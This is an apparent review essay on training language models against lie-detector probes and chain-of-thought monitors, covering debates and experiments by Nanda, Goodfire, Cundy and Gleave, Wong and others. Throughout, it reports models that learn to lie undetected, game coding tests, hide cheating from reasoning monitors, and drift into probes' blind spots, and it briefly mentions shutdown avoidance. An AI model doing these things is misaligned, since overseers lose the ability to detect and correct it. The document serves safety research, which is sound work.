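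Forum posts in July 2026 made a similar argument about the behaviour itself. A tendency to avoid being shut down helps with almost any other goal, so training keeps rewarding it, and a model can probably learn to represent it in a way that one linear probe misses. A shortcut that the model learned early and doesn't need should be easier to remove. The image generator that learned to leave people out of its farmers' markets was an easier case, because nothing in its reward favoured including people.

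### Different ways to use a probe

Nanda separates several practices that a ban would treat alike. A developer can backpropagate through a probe's score, use the score as a reward without passing gradients through it, or alter the activations during training, for instance by removing the direction that represents an unwanted concept. The developer can combine any of these with regular retraining of the probe.

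Nanda is less worried about using a probe's score as a plain reward than about backpropagating through the probe, which gives the optimiser detailed information on how to defeat it. The usual argument for his view is that a plain reward reinforces answers the model already writes. Suppose it writes 32 answers, half of them cheats, and the probe misses one cheat in 16. Then 16 of the 17 answers that pass are honest, so the first updates mostly reinforce honesty. Backpropagation also pushes the model directly towards defeating the probe, even if it hasn't yet written an answer that does so. The plain reward's advantage shrinks over time, because as obvious cheats become rare, the ones the probe misses make up a growing share of the remaining cheating.

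One commenter disagrees, arguing that backpropagating through one probe will most likely defeat only that probe, while a model trained on reward without that gradient may learn a more general way of thinking that doesn't trigger probes at all. If he is right, removing the gradient would make a probe last longer, but when it failed, the developer's other probes would fail too. Nanda replies that someone should run the experiment.

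#### Retraining the probe

A developer might retrain the probe every 100 steps to keep up with the model's changing activations. Nanda thinks this would make the training more effective but also more dangerous. A developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one to the finished model. If the developer has trained against each new probe, the model may develop representations that no probe can read.

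Another commenter challenges this. After some training, the model may have kept its representations, shifted them so that a new probe still works, or shifted them so that no new probe does. The commenter asks why a developer who accepted the risk of the last outcome at the start should consider that risk worse after successfully retraining the probe once, since this shows only that the representations can shift, not that they can shift so far that no new probe works.

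Nanda replies that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". Both arguments can be right. If each round has a 5% chance of making the model unreadable to probes, the next round is no riskier than the last, but the chance that the model has become unreadable after 20 rounds is 64%. It is unknown how the risk per round changes as training continues.

The same commenter proposes recomputing the probe at every training step from fixed sets of honest and dishonest examples, and letting gradients run through that computation too. Training would then reward the model for keeping the two sets easy to tell apart, and rotating its representations wouldn't let it evade the probe, because the probe would rotate with them. The model could still represent dishonesty in a more complicated way that a linear probe can't detect. It could also keep the fixed examples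 separate while representing a new kind of dishonesty differently.

#### The purpose of the training

Nanda guesses that using a probe to improve a model's coding style, or its grasp of a user's culture, would do much less harm to later audits than using one to remove deception. Using a probe to reduce reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the intended task, lies in between. This makes the model more useful, but might also damage the developer's ability to detect deception in general.

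Nanda doesn't expect leading developers to adopt any of these methods soon, because their training systems are complex and expensive to disrupt. A commenter estimates that he could add a probe's score to the reward in a few days at most, and Nanda concedes that this version would be only "fairly annoying". Engineering difficulty therefore seems a weak safeguard against adding the score to the reward, which most people in this debate consider the less dangerous version.

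### Separating beliefs from rewards

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, and thinks that training one on interpretability tools in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. He defends a different design, modelled on the human brain.

People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system can read beliefs, much as a probe reads activations. He thinks this works as well as it does because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simplified version, a list of numbers $b$ represents a thought or plan on the belief side, and the desire for it is a weighted sum:

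$$\text{desire}=v^{\top}b.$$

Prediction errors train the system that produces $b$, while reward trains only the weights $v$. A detector that reads $b$ and feeds into the reward can make a plan less attractive, but it can't directly change how the system represents the plan. An ordinary language model has no such division, because the same update can change both what the model tends to do and how it represents its actions.

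Byrnes concedes in a footnote added in February 2026 that the indirect pressure remains. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed, because the reward can't directly create a deceptive plan that escapes the detector.

A reader suggested that compassion is robust in people because an accurate understanding of other people's feelings is useful for so much else. Byrnes answers that this usefulness preserves the understanding but doesn't guarantee that the detector keeps its access to it. A person can understand that someone is angry and still have learned not to react. This weakens the hope that a model can't disguise a feature it relies on without performing worse, because the model can use the information without keeping it where a particular probe can read it.

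Readers also proposed doing something similar in language models by applying updates from a detector-based reward only to the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether such parameters exist, or whether a developer could create them without making the model less capable. Running the probe on a frozen copy also removes the direct pressure, but the copy may fail to recognise a form of cheating that the trained model discovers later. Byrnes's design avoids this problem because its belief system keeps learning.

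### Keeping a different test in reserve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, however, thinks developers may train on some measures of alignment, provided they keep at least one other measure and never train on it or anything remotely similar.

MacDermott's example shows why using a detector in training could be attractive. A developer has two tests that are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Using both as final tests yields an aligned model 90% of the time, but only 9% of models pass both, so the developer would have to train about 11 models to get one that passes, which is infeasible for a large model.

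Suppose instead that the developer trains on one test. This training repairs half of the models the test would have caught and conceals the other half, so about 50 of every 100 models are aligned. A model that passes the untouched test is again 90% likely to be aligned, and the developer needs only about two attempts to get one that passes.

That result depends on the tests being independent. If the models that learned to pass the first test also pass the second, the probability is only 52%. The developer would see nearly every model pass and might take this as a sign of success.

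The difficult part of applying Kokotajlo's rule is therefore judging whether two detectors are "remotely similar". They can share blind spots from the start, or they can make different mistakes at first and then fail together when training changes the model. A low correlation between their errors before training rules out only the first case. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment. A developer is always choosing which measures to train on and which to hold back, and the choice affects both the cost of retraining and the ability to measure alignment.

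Developers can also put training pressure on a measure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns Anthropic's training on its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write before answering. Redwood warns that developers can easily put pressure on properties they intended to hold out, and that their evaluations may then be badly misleading. Because a reserved detector may have been used in training despite a policy against it, an auditor should check the training records for every such detector.

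#### Who has to prove what

The commenter who stressed the order of activations, reasoning and answers expects developers to use any technique that helps with capability or deployment unless someone has shown that it makes models conceal things. He considers this burden of proof completely backwards. He fears that a method will seem to solve reward hacking when nobody has a trusted detector that has been kept out of training.

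Nanda thinks outsiders could easily run the necessary experiments, and says he would probably assign one to a junior researcher. But to justify stopping the practice, he thinks critics would have to show that concealment occurs and also that the method either fails at its job or breaks a tool that matters. When he wrote, he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and thought internals had proved useful only in probes for misuse. The second point is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI uses activation probes as the bottom layer of its monitoring.

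The commenter has the stronger case about the last trusted detector. In an experiment, researchers can plant a known behaviour and count how often training removes or conceals it. In a real model they need a working detector to make that count, so a developer who has trained on the only one can't show afterwards that the behaviour was removed rather than concealed. The argument is much weaker when the detector is one of several probes that have been shown to fail separately.

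### The dispute over Goodfire

These arguments became heated in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire published its plans. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares current training to steering a bus by its rear-view mirror, because developers find out what a model has learned only afterwards. The company wants to inspect each update before applying it.

Goodfire's example is a set of maths solutions written in pirate language. Training on them teaches a model both maths and pirate speech. Goodfire splits the gradient into components, attaches a description to each, and aims to keep the maths and remove the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because training on the data still rewards pirate speech, and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms can keep the maths without the pirate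 speech, and calls its principle "not fighting backprop". Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might select what the trained model should learn from each example.

Critics in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* reply that this would help only if the developer could identify and correctly interpret every component. Otherwise, they argue, the training pressure moves into the parts that nobody understands. The pirate example doesn't answer this objection, because anyone can tell whether a model talks like a pirate, while a developer would have no such easy way to check whether deleting deception had worked.

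Goodfire accepts that naively backpropagating through a probe teaches the model to fool it. It cites its own experiment with a probe on a frozen copy of the model as evidence that other methods can work. Mowshowitz, in *AI #177 Part 2* (2026), agrees that the frozen copy is an improvement, but expects that with enough pressure the model being trained would learn to produce text that misleads the frozen copy. He suspects that the experiment didn't apply enough pressure to reveal the problem.

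The company's answer resembles Kokotajlo's. The company would train with tools that need little computation, such as sparse autoencoders, and test with slower, more powerful ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model at length. It admits that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how different they can be. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a leading model.

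Part of the dispute is commercial. Goodfire's *Our Series B* lists the intentional design of models as one of two main uses for its platform, and critics expect the company to sell the method to the leading laboratories. Nanda doubts this because, he says, there are only about five possible customers, and each could rebuild a useful method itself. If he is right, the laboratories could adopt the method whether or not Goodfire sells it, so the company's intentions matter less than whether the method is safe.

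### What experiments would have to show

The two sides agree that a model can learn to fool a detector. They differ on several points that experiments could test:

- **Repair against concealment.** Supporters need training to repair enough models for each one it conceals, and the required ratio rises with the quality of the detector. Measuring it takes tasks where researchers know independently whether the model misbehaved, including tasks where honesty costs the model a lot of reward.
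- **Spread to other detectors.** A reserve test is useful only if it still recognises the behaviour that the trained detector now misses. Researchers have to measure this on bad behaviour that survived the training, since fresh examples from an untrained model could look fine.
- **The effect of removing gradients.** Nanda expects a plain reward to do less damage than backpropagation, and his critic expects its damage to reach more probes. To separate these views, an experiment would have to compare both methods at the same level of remaining misbehaviour and then test probes that neither had used.
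- **Recovery by retraining.** If a new probe works after training against a fixed one, the information is still accessible. Whether that remains true after many rounds of retraining and further training is a separate measurement.
- **More pressure and more capable models.** Goodfire reports that its method held up over billions of tokens, while Mowshowitz expects failure further on. A result from one small model and a short run can't decide between them, but a series of longer runs could show whether concealment levels off or keeps growing.

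## Training with an activation detector: setups and results

By late 2026, several groups had trained language models with activation detectors and then checked both. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label answers. Wehner and Fritz compared training on a probe's labels with training on gradients through a probe. Prasad and colleagues took rewards from a frozen copy of the model, and Wong and colleagues penalised answers that a probe on the live model flagged. Fel and colleagues tried several of these arrangements. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

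| Experiment | Activations read | What training receives | Who writes the training texts | Pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cundy and Gleave, reinforcement learning | Original model | Labels, through a reward model | The model in training | Indirect |
| Cundy and Gleave, preference training | Original model | Labels | Other language models, in advance | Indirect, through fixed pairs |
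| Wehner and Fritz, preference training | Original model | Labels | The original model, in advance | Indirect, through fixed pairs |
| Wehner and Fritz, imitation | Live model | Gradient | People | Direct |
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | Score | The model in training | Indirect |
| Wong and colleagues | Live model | Score | The model in training | Indirect, though activations can change |
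| Fel and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Live model or frozen copy | Gradient or score | The model in training | Both, or indirect only |

Indirect pressure alone produced everything from honest models to models that lied nine times in ten.

### A lie detector that decides who checks the answers

Each of Cundy and Gleave's 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

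The experiment simulates a company with two kinds of labeller. Inexpensive labellers don't notice lies and tend to prefer the deceptive answer, while expensive ones recognise lies and prefer the truth. A lie detector determines which answers the expensive labellers see. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the examples. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, the truth earns 1 and a caught lie earns −1.

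A company might want such a detector because it can catch more lies with about the same number of reviews. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and the company can afford 18,000 reviews. If it picks answers to review at random, it catches 15% of the lies, so a lie earns 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 = 1.55 on average, more than the truth. A detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers needs about as many reviews, including those for its own training data, and lowers a lie's average reward to −0.4.

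In general, if the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies at random earns

$$2(1-t)-t = 2-3t,$$

which is less than the truth earns once $t$ exceeds one third. Depending on the threshold, Cundy and Gleave's detector caught between 35% and 99.8% of lies, so lying at random never paid. Lying could pay only if the model favoured lies that the detector misses.

The simulated labellers turn these rewards into preferences. They choose the lie over the truth with probability

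$$\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

The formula gives a 73% chance that labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth, and a 12% chance for a caught lie. The paper gives 5% for a caught lie, which would fit a reward of −2. The discrepancy matters little here, because labellers prefer the truth on average once the detector catches about 38% of lies using the 12% figure, or about 34% using the 5% figure.

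Cundy and Gleave then trained models on the labels in two ways. In preference training, the model learned from the fixed pairs. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model first learned to predict the labels, and the policy then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the reward model scored. Neither method used the detector after the labelling, so both apply only indirect pressure.

#### Accuracy and exploration

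Three of the trained models illustrate the range of results. For comparison, the original model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Preference training | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, deception rose sharply as the detector caught fewer lies. Models were mostly honest when it caught more than 90% of lies, but deceptive more than 85% of the time when it caught fewer than about 70% to 75%. (In an appendix, the jump is nearer 60%.) With preference training, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

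The step makes the choice of threshold unusually important. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. A developer who sets a very low false-alarm rate to avoid expensive reviews could end up with a model that lies almost all the time.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers to the same question and learns which ones score best, so it can discover what distinguishes a rewarded lie from a punished one. Preference training provides only one pair of answers per question, so the model can't easily separate the relevant feature from the other differences between the two answers. It can still learn how often labellers prefer lies. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, a model that lied at that rate would deceive about 23% of the time. The trained model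 deceived 15% of the time, which is closer to 23% than to the reinforcement-learning results.

When Cundy and Gleave improved the reward model by training it on the true reward values instead of the noisy preferences, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies, rather than 60%, before the policy became honest. The better reward model had presumably learned more about which lies go undetected. More capable models need fewer examples to learn such patterns, so the safe range of detection rates may not stay the same for them. Results for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters varied too much to show a trend with size.

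#### The KL penalty

When reinforcement learning used a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the outcome depended on the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. At $\beta$ below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and answers became repetitive as the penalty weakened further. Deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference in preference training.

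The penalty works here because the reference model rarely lies, so any policy that lies most of the time has to move far from it. With a dishonest reference model, the same penalty would help preserve the dishonesty. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models can use penalties this strong, since training for reasoning increasingly uses low values of $\beta$.

#### What happened to the detector's scores

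Nearly every answer from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's threshold. But many of the lies still scored much higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. The model had therefore largely evaded the threshold rather than degraded the detector's ability to separate lies from truthful answers. Because the scores came from the original model's activations, the result doesn't show whether the detector would work on the trained model's own activations.

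Cundy and Gleave also tried treating the detector's verdict as final, with no expensive review of flagged answers. This saves 48,600 reviews if the detector catches 80% of 60,000 lies and wrongly flags 1% of 60,000 truthful answers. Training this way produced mostly honest models when the detector caught between 80% and 90% of lies, but deception increased again above 90%, partly because of a single bad run. Catching more than 90% of lies requires a threshold so low that many truthful answers are also punished, and those mistakes may teach the model what the detector reacts to instead of teaching it to be honest. Sending flagged answers to a reliable reviewer removes those mistakes from the training data.

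The experiment used only one dataset, in which every lie contradicts facts in the prompt. A model that is wrong about the world or misleads by omission is harder for both the detector and the expensive labeller to judge.

### Labels from a probe and gradients through one

Wehner and Fritz used toxicity, which a text classifier can measure independently of any probe. After training, they tested the probes used in training, held-out probes trained beforehand on other examples, and new probes trained on the finished model. The original model gave toxic answers 22% to 23% of the time.

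| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference pairs labelled by a text classifier | 11% | n/a | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs labelled by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs labelled by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitating toxic comments, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
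| Imitating toxic comments, gradient through one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitating toxic comments, gradient through ten probes in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The run that used no probe had the worst AUROCs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's labels encourages a model to keep the features the probe reads, because they help to tell the better answer from the worse one. The evidence for this is thin because they ran each setup once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. If the AUROCs come from the same prompts, the text-classifier run's AUROC of 0.866 is based on only 11 toxic answers and has a standard error of about 0.07. In that case, the gap between 0.866 and 0.938 could easily be due to chance.

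The gradient had little effect on behaviour. It reduced toxicity by three answers in a hundred, a difference well within chance. In a separate test that used ten probes in turn, toxicity was 40% without a penalty, 37% with a penalty of strength $\lambda = 1$, and 34% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$.

Training with the penalty also barely lowered the probes' AUROC. The single training probe scored 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, and a retrained probe reached 0.973. Every comment in this training set was toxic, so the model could reduce the penalty by lowering the probe's score on all text equally. Wehner and Fritz suspect that something like this happened, since it would leave the ranking of texts mostly intact. If so, the high AUROC could hide evasion.

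The table does not establish that labels are safer than gradients, because its two halves differ in too many other ways. Preference training rewarded the less toxic of the model's own answers, while the imitation runs trained the model to reproduce comments written by people, with the probe working against that goal. The baselines also differ, since one trains on a text classifier's labels and the other has no detector. A clean test would keep the texts and the goal the same and change only whether the gradient passes through the probe.

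### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Checking such claims normally requires a language model with web search, so they trained probes to imitate its verdicts. The process has four steps:

1. One probe finds the parts of an answer that make checkable claims.
2. A second estimates whether each claim is false.
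3. If the second probe fires, a separate prompt asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections.

The grades are the main part of the reward. The grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy, so there is no direct pressure. The reward also depends on the original model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic, which makes it harder to score well with strange text. Using the probes for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the model with web search.

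#### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only about 10 percentage points came from a change in the model's ordinary answers. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing its answer, which made later claims more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves, after the probes had chosen the best of 32 attempts.

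The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. In an online summary, Prasad and colleagues note that it got nearly 25 points from the effect on later text alone. Training therefore accounts for about 27 of the 58 points, and most of those 27 depend on keeping the monitoring running.

The 10-point improvement doesn't seem to come from caution alone, because the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6). Another language model compared 1,000 pairs of answers and picked the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

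#### Whether the probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues ran the detection probes on the trained model's own activations. Between 85% and 88% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. These rates were measured after training, so they don't show how much detection changed. The detection probes were also not used in the reward, so training put less pressure on them than on the grading probes.

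The researchers used the grading probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, with activations from either the trained model or the frozen copy. The success rates were practically the same. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run and tests only how the probes rank attempts, not whether an old threshold would still work.

A probe may also keep working after training because its input activations barely changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) excludes four models trained with reinforcement learning for this reason. Their activations were almost identical to those of the original models, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and a probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. By contrast, the fixed probe in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* lost 0.15 during ordinary training on code.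 A claim that a probe still works after training is therefore hard to interpret without a measurement of how much the activations changed.

The task was also favourable, because a model that doesn't know a fact can nearly always say so, and a good retraction earns a high reward without any new knowledge. The trained model corrected 22% of the false claims that the system detected and properly retracted 36%. An assistant that can't solve a programming problem has no such easy way to earn its reward. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result. They work for Goodfire, which sells Silico, a platform for this kind of model design, so independent replications would be especially useful.

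Other projects that use a frozen copy show how hard it is to judge a reward probe. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* found that a probe's accuracy and calibration weren't enough to predict whether training with it would succeed. *Drop the Act* measures reasoning written for show partly with the same frozen probe that supplies its training signal, so a lower score could mean that the model writes less of this reasoning or that it writes it in a way the probe misses. Prasad and colleagues evaluated the final answers using the model with web search, which is a stronger test, although the probes had learned from that model's labels.

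### Penalties from a probe on the live model

Wong and colleagues studied a cheating coding assistant, Qwen3-4B. It earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and it could pass by writing its own version of the test function. The probe read activations from the model being trained, but training used only the probe's output, and no gradient passed through the probe.

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, the model trained without a detector cheated on 79% of test problems. With a penalty based on the probe, it cheated on none in three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy did worse, because the model learned to cheat in one of its three runs.

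The 2026 experiments ran each setup ten times, trained for twice as many steps, and used a probe trained on examples from other tasks. The models now cheated in most runs and became slightly worse at honest coding than before training. Wong and colleagues found that a model can learn to evade a live probe even when training uses only the probe's verdict.

The probes' training data probably explain much of the difference. The 2025 probe had been trained on examples of this exact kind of cheating. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on cheating from three unmonitored runs, it suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, though, the probe became less reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for the same text was on average 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's.

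Activations moved in the probe's blind direction even though the gradient for this setup has no direct term. A possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that when training makes a low-scoring answer more likely, it also strengthens the internal computation that produced the answer, which may include whatever lowered the score. The shift tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

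#### Penalising an answer or dropping it

A developer can screen flagged answers, leaving them out of the training update instead of penalising them. Wong and colleagues found no shift in the probe's readings with screening. In some runs the model still learned to cheat, because cheats that the probe missed stayed in the training data and received full reward.

Screening can also fail if the detector flags too much. In one run described in *Steering RL Training*, the detector removed more than half of the answers. Because honest solutions were rare, the few cheats that got through then had a large effect on each update. Screening seems better when the developer needs the detector to keep working afterwards, and a penalty seems better when stopping the cheating matters more.

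#### How large the penalty has to be

The reward values allow a rough calculation of when honesty pays. Suppose the detector catches a share $c$ of cheats and flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, the model solves a share $s$ of problems honestly, and the penalty is $P$ times the reward for passing the tests. Take that reward as 1 and ignore the points for compiling. A cheat earns $1-Pc$ on average and an honest attempt earns $s-Pf$, so honesty pays better if

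$$P(c-f) > 1-s.$$

When cheating usually began, the model was solving about 35% of problems, so with $P=1$, $c-f$ has to exceed 0.65. A detector that is right 90% of the time in both directions has a difference of 0.8, which is enough. With $P=2$, a difference of 0.33 is enough, but with $P=0.5$, even a perfect detector isn't.

This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that light penalties didn't stop the cheating and heavier ones worked better. But with the heaviest penalty, which was twice the reward for passing and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed and produced almost only wrong answers.

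The formula also shows why it matters whether the model can earn high reward honestly. Wong and colleagues tried three sets of problems, and the untrained model could solve 20%, 38% and 49% of them respectively. With $P=1$, the required values of $c-f$ are 0.80, 0.62 and 0.51. Difficulty mattered even without a detector, as every run on the hardest set learned to cheat, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set made little difference, which suggests that the easier problems didn't just delay cheating.

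The weak point in the calculation is $c$, because it depends on the cheats that the model writes during training, not those in a validation set. In a task where the model wrote biographies and was rewarded for including more facts, the probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to invent facts. A real detector's errors follow patterns that a model can learn. Simulated detectors with random errors suppressed cheating at least as well as real detectors with the same or higher initial accuracy.

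Applying these lessons to other tasks gave mixed results. In a medical task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The original probe penalty did not reduce this behaviour, but a lower threshold, easier questions and screening together reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In the biography task, the reduction from the same changes was only 9 points.

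#### Cheating that anyone can see

A probe is worth these risks only if it adds something to a check of the output. In a small experiment described in a 2026 forum post, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on arithmetic using a faulty checker that accepted either the correct answer or a wrong one given in the prompt. The model learned to copy the wrong answer. A probe distinguished copying from honest work with an AUROC of 0.998, but simply comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt caught every case. Before the model began to write, the probe did little better than chance (AUROC 0.565), so it gave no useful early warning.

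The experimenter then changed the checker to require several lines of working, hoping that the model would learn to fake them. Instead, honest accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, and the disguised cheat appeared too rarely for training to reinforce it. The experiment used one small model and single runs, so it is weak evidence about larger models, which explore more varied answers. But it is a good reason to compare a probe with simple output checks before training on the probe. If a program can recognise the cheating, a developer can use that program in training and keep the probe out of it.

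### What changes when the gradient passes through the probe

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the gradient. A November 2026 Goodfire paper by Fel and colleagues comes closest. They used a probe to discourage reward hacking. Backpropagating through the probe's score suppressed the hacking but substantially degraded the original probe, though a newly fitted linear probe could then detect the behaviour. When they used the score without backpropagating through it, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

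This supports Nanda's expectation that a plain score damages the probe less than backpropagation does. It doesn't settle whether the damage from a plain score spreads more widely to other probes, as his critic predicted. The result is more favourable than that of Wong and colleagues, who saw sizeable shifts without any gradient. The two groups used different models, tasks and probes, and the more favourable result comes from the company that sells the method. Detaching the score probably helps, but it may not be enough to preserve a live probe.

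Fel and colleagues also trained models to give fewer harmful answers, using either a fixed direction on a frozen copy of the model or probes that they updated throughout training. The frozen copy led to less harmful answers that were equally useful, and harmfulness remained easier to detect in the trained model. This suggests that a probe can be a good training signal without being updated as the model changes. The result also fits Nanda's concern that repeatedly retraining a probe increases the pressure on everything a probe could read.

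Fel and colleagues found that refitting a linear probe was enough in most of their runs. They write that refitting would fail if training erased the concept from the layer the probe reads, or left it in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can recover.

They also propose penalising a model's *reliance* on a concept, meaning how much the concept changes the model's decision. The methods above instead penalise the concept's *expression*, meaning its presence in the model's text or activations. A model that screens job applications, for example, may need to represent an applicant's gender to write a correct reply, but its rating shouldn't change if the gender does. The reliance penalty estimates how much the rating would respond to a change along the concept's direction in the activations, and training reduces that response.

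A model can satisfy such a penalty by ignoring the concept when it makes the decision, so it does not need to hide the concept from a probe. Fel and colleagues used this method in preference training on models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and it reduced the models' tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. They did not change the preference data, and the models kept their general abilities. A linear probe could still read the concept after training, but the developer had to refit it because the original probe did not always keep working. Penalizing reliance on a concept also suits only some problems. It can stop a model from preferring an answer because it flatters the user, but a coding assistant that rewrites its tests has to stop doing so, whatever its reasons.

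## Training against monitors that read text

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning receives sampled words, so no gradient can pass back through it to the model. If discreteness protects detectors, this kind of monitor should be among the safest to use in training, but the best-known test of that idea, which OpenAI published in March 2025, gave evidence against it.

### What written reasoning reveals

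The monitors read the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares to showing one's working. Writing out the steps helps the model with harder problems and gives safety researchers something to check.

When the coding assistant changes a test, it could be cheating or correcting a faulty test, and the code may not show which. If it has written that it can't find the bug and will change the test instead, that text shows it was cheating. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives a more general reason to value a model's written reasoning. Current models can't do much step-by-step reasoning without writing it down, and an elaborate plan to subvert human control would probably need a lot of such reasoning.

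In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expressed little confidence that any leading model fully and accurately reports its reasoning, because models in studies have left out unflattering information. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview doesn't seem to reliably hide or misrepresent the reasoning it does in its chain of thought. OpenAI relies more heavily on this text. It calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing or about to do, and OpenAI has so far depended partly on chains of thought for it.

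*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out a position shared by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Its subtitle describes monitorability as a "new and fragile opportunity", and training is one of the things that could break it.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

In the OpenAI experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks where it could make the tests pass without writing the required code. A monitor read the model's reasoning to look for this cheating. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

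All of the pressure was indirect, as it is for a probe on a frozen copy, so the result shows that removing the gradient is not enough to keep a detector reliable.

It doesn't follow that every text monitor would fail in the same way. A monitor of reasoning has a weakness that a monitor of answers lacks. An answer that cheats has to contain the cheat, but many different pieces of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so the text can change while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose an honest partial fix earns 0.6, a cheat earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the monitor flags the reasoning:

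| What the model does | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Cheats, and the monitor flags the reasoning | 0.5 |
| Fixes the program honestly, in part | 0.6 |
| Cheats, and the monitor finds nothing in the reasoning | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honesty pay better than open cheating, but concealed cheating pays better than both.

Baker and colleagues let the monitor see the model's reasoning but not its code edits or tool use. They did this to study the effect on the reasoning in isolation, and acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural. Josh Levy, in a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, says he thinks this restriction made concealment the easiest solution. In the example, suppose the monitor also reads the code and catches a share $c$ of the cheats whose reasoning doesn't reveal them. Those cheats now earn $1-0.5c$ on average, which is less than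 0.6 once $c$ exceeds 80%. A monitor with the full record might therefore have pushed the model towards honest work, but only if it was good at recognising cheating from the code.

#### Rewards that conflict

A Google DeepMind paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, offers a way to predict when training will damage the reasoning as evidence. It divides the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the chain of thought, then asks how the two relate:

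- The parts are *in conflict* if the reasoning that earns a good answer loses reward in the chain of thought. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that this makes the reasoning less monitorable.
- They are *orthogonal* if one has no bearing on the other. The prediction is no effect.
- They are *aligned* if the same reasoning does well on both, which should make monitoring easier.

Kaufmann and colleagues classified a set of training environments this way and trained language models in them. Conflicting rewards reduced monitorability but were also difficult to optimise. This difficulty gives a developer some protection, since a model that needs certain reasoning to reach a good answer can't simply stop writing it.

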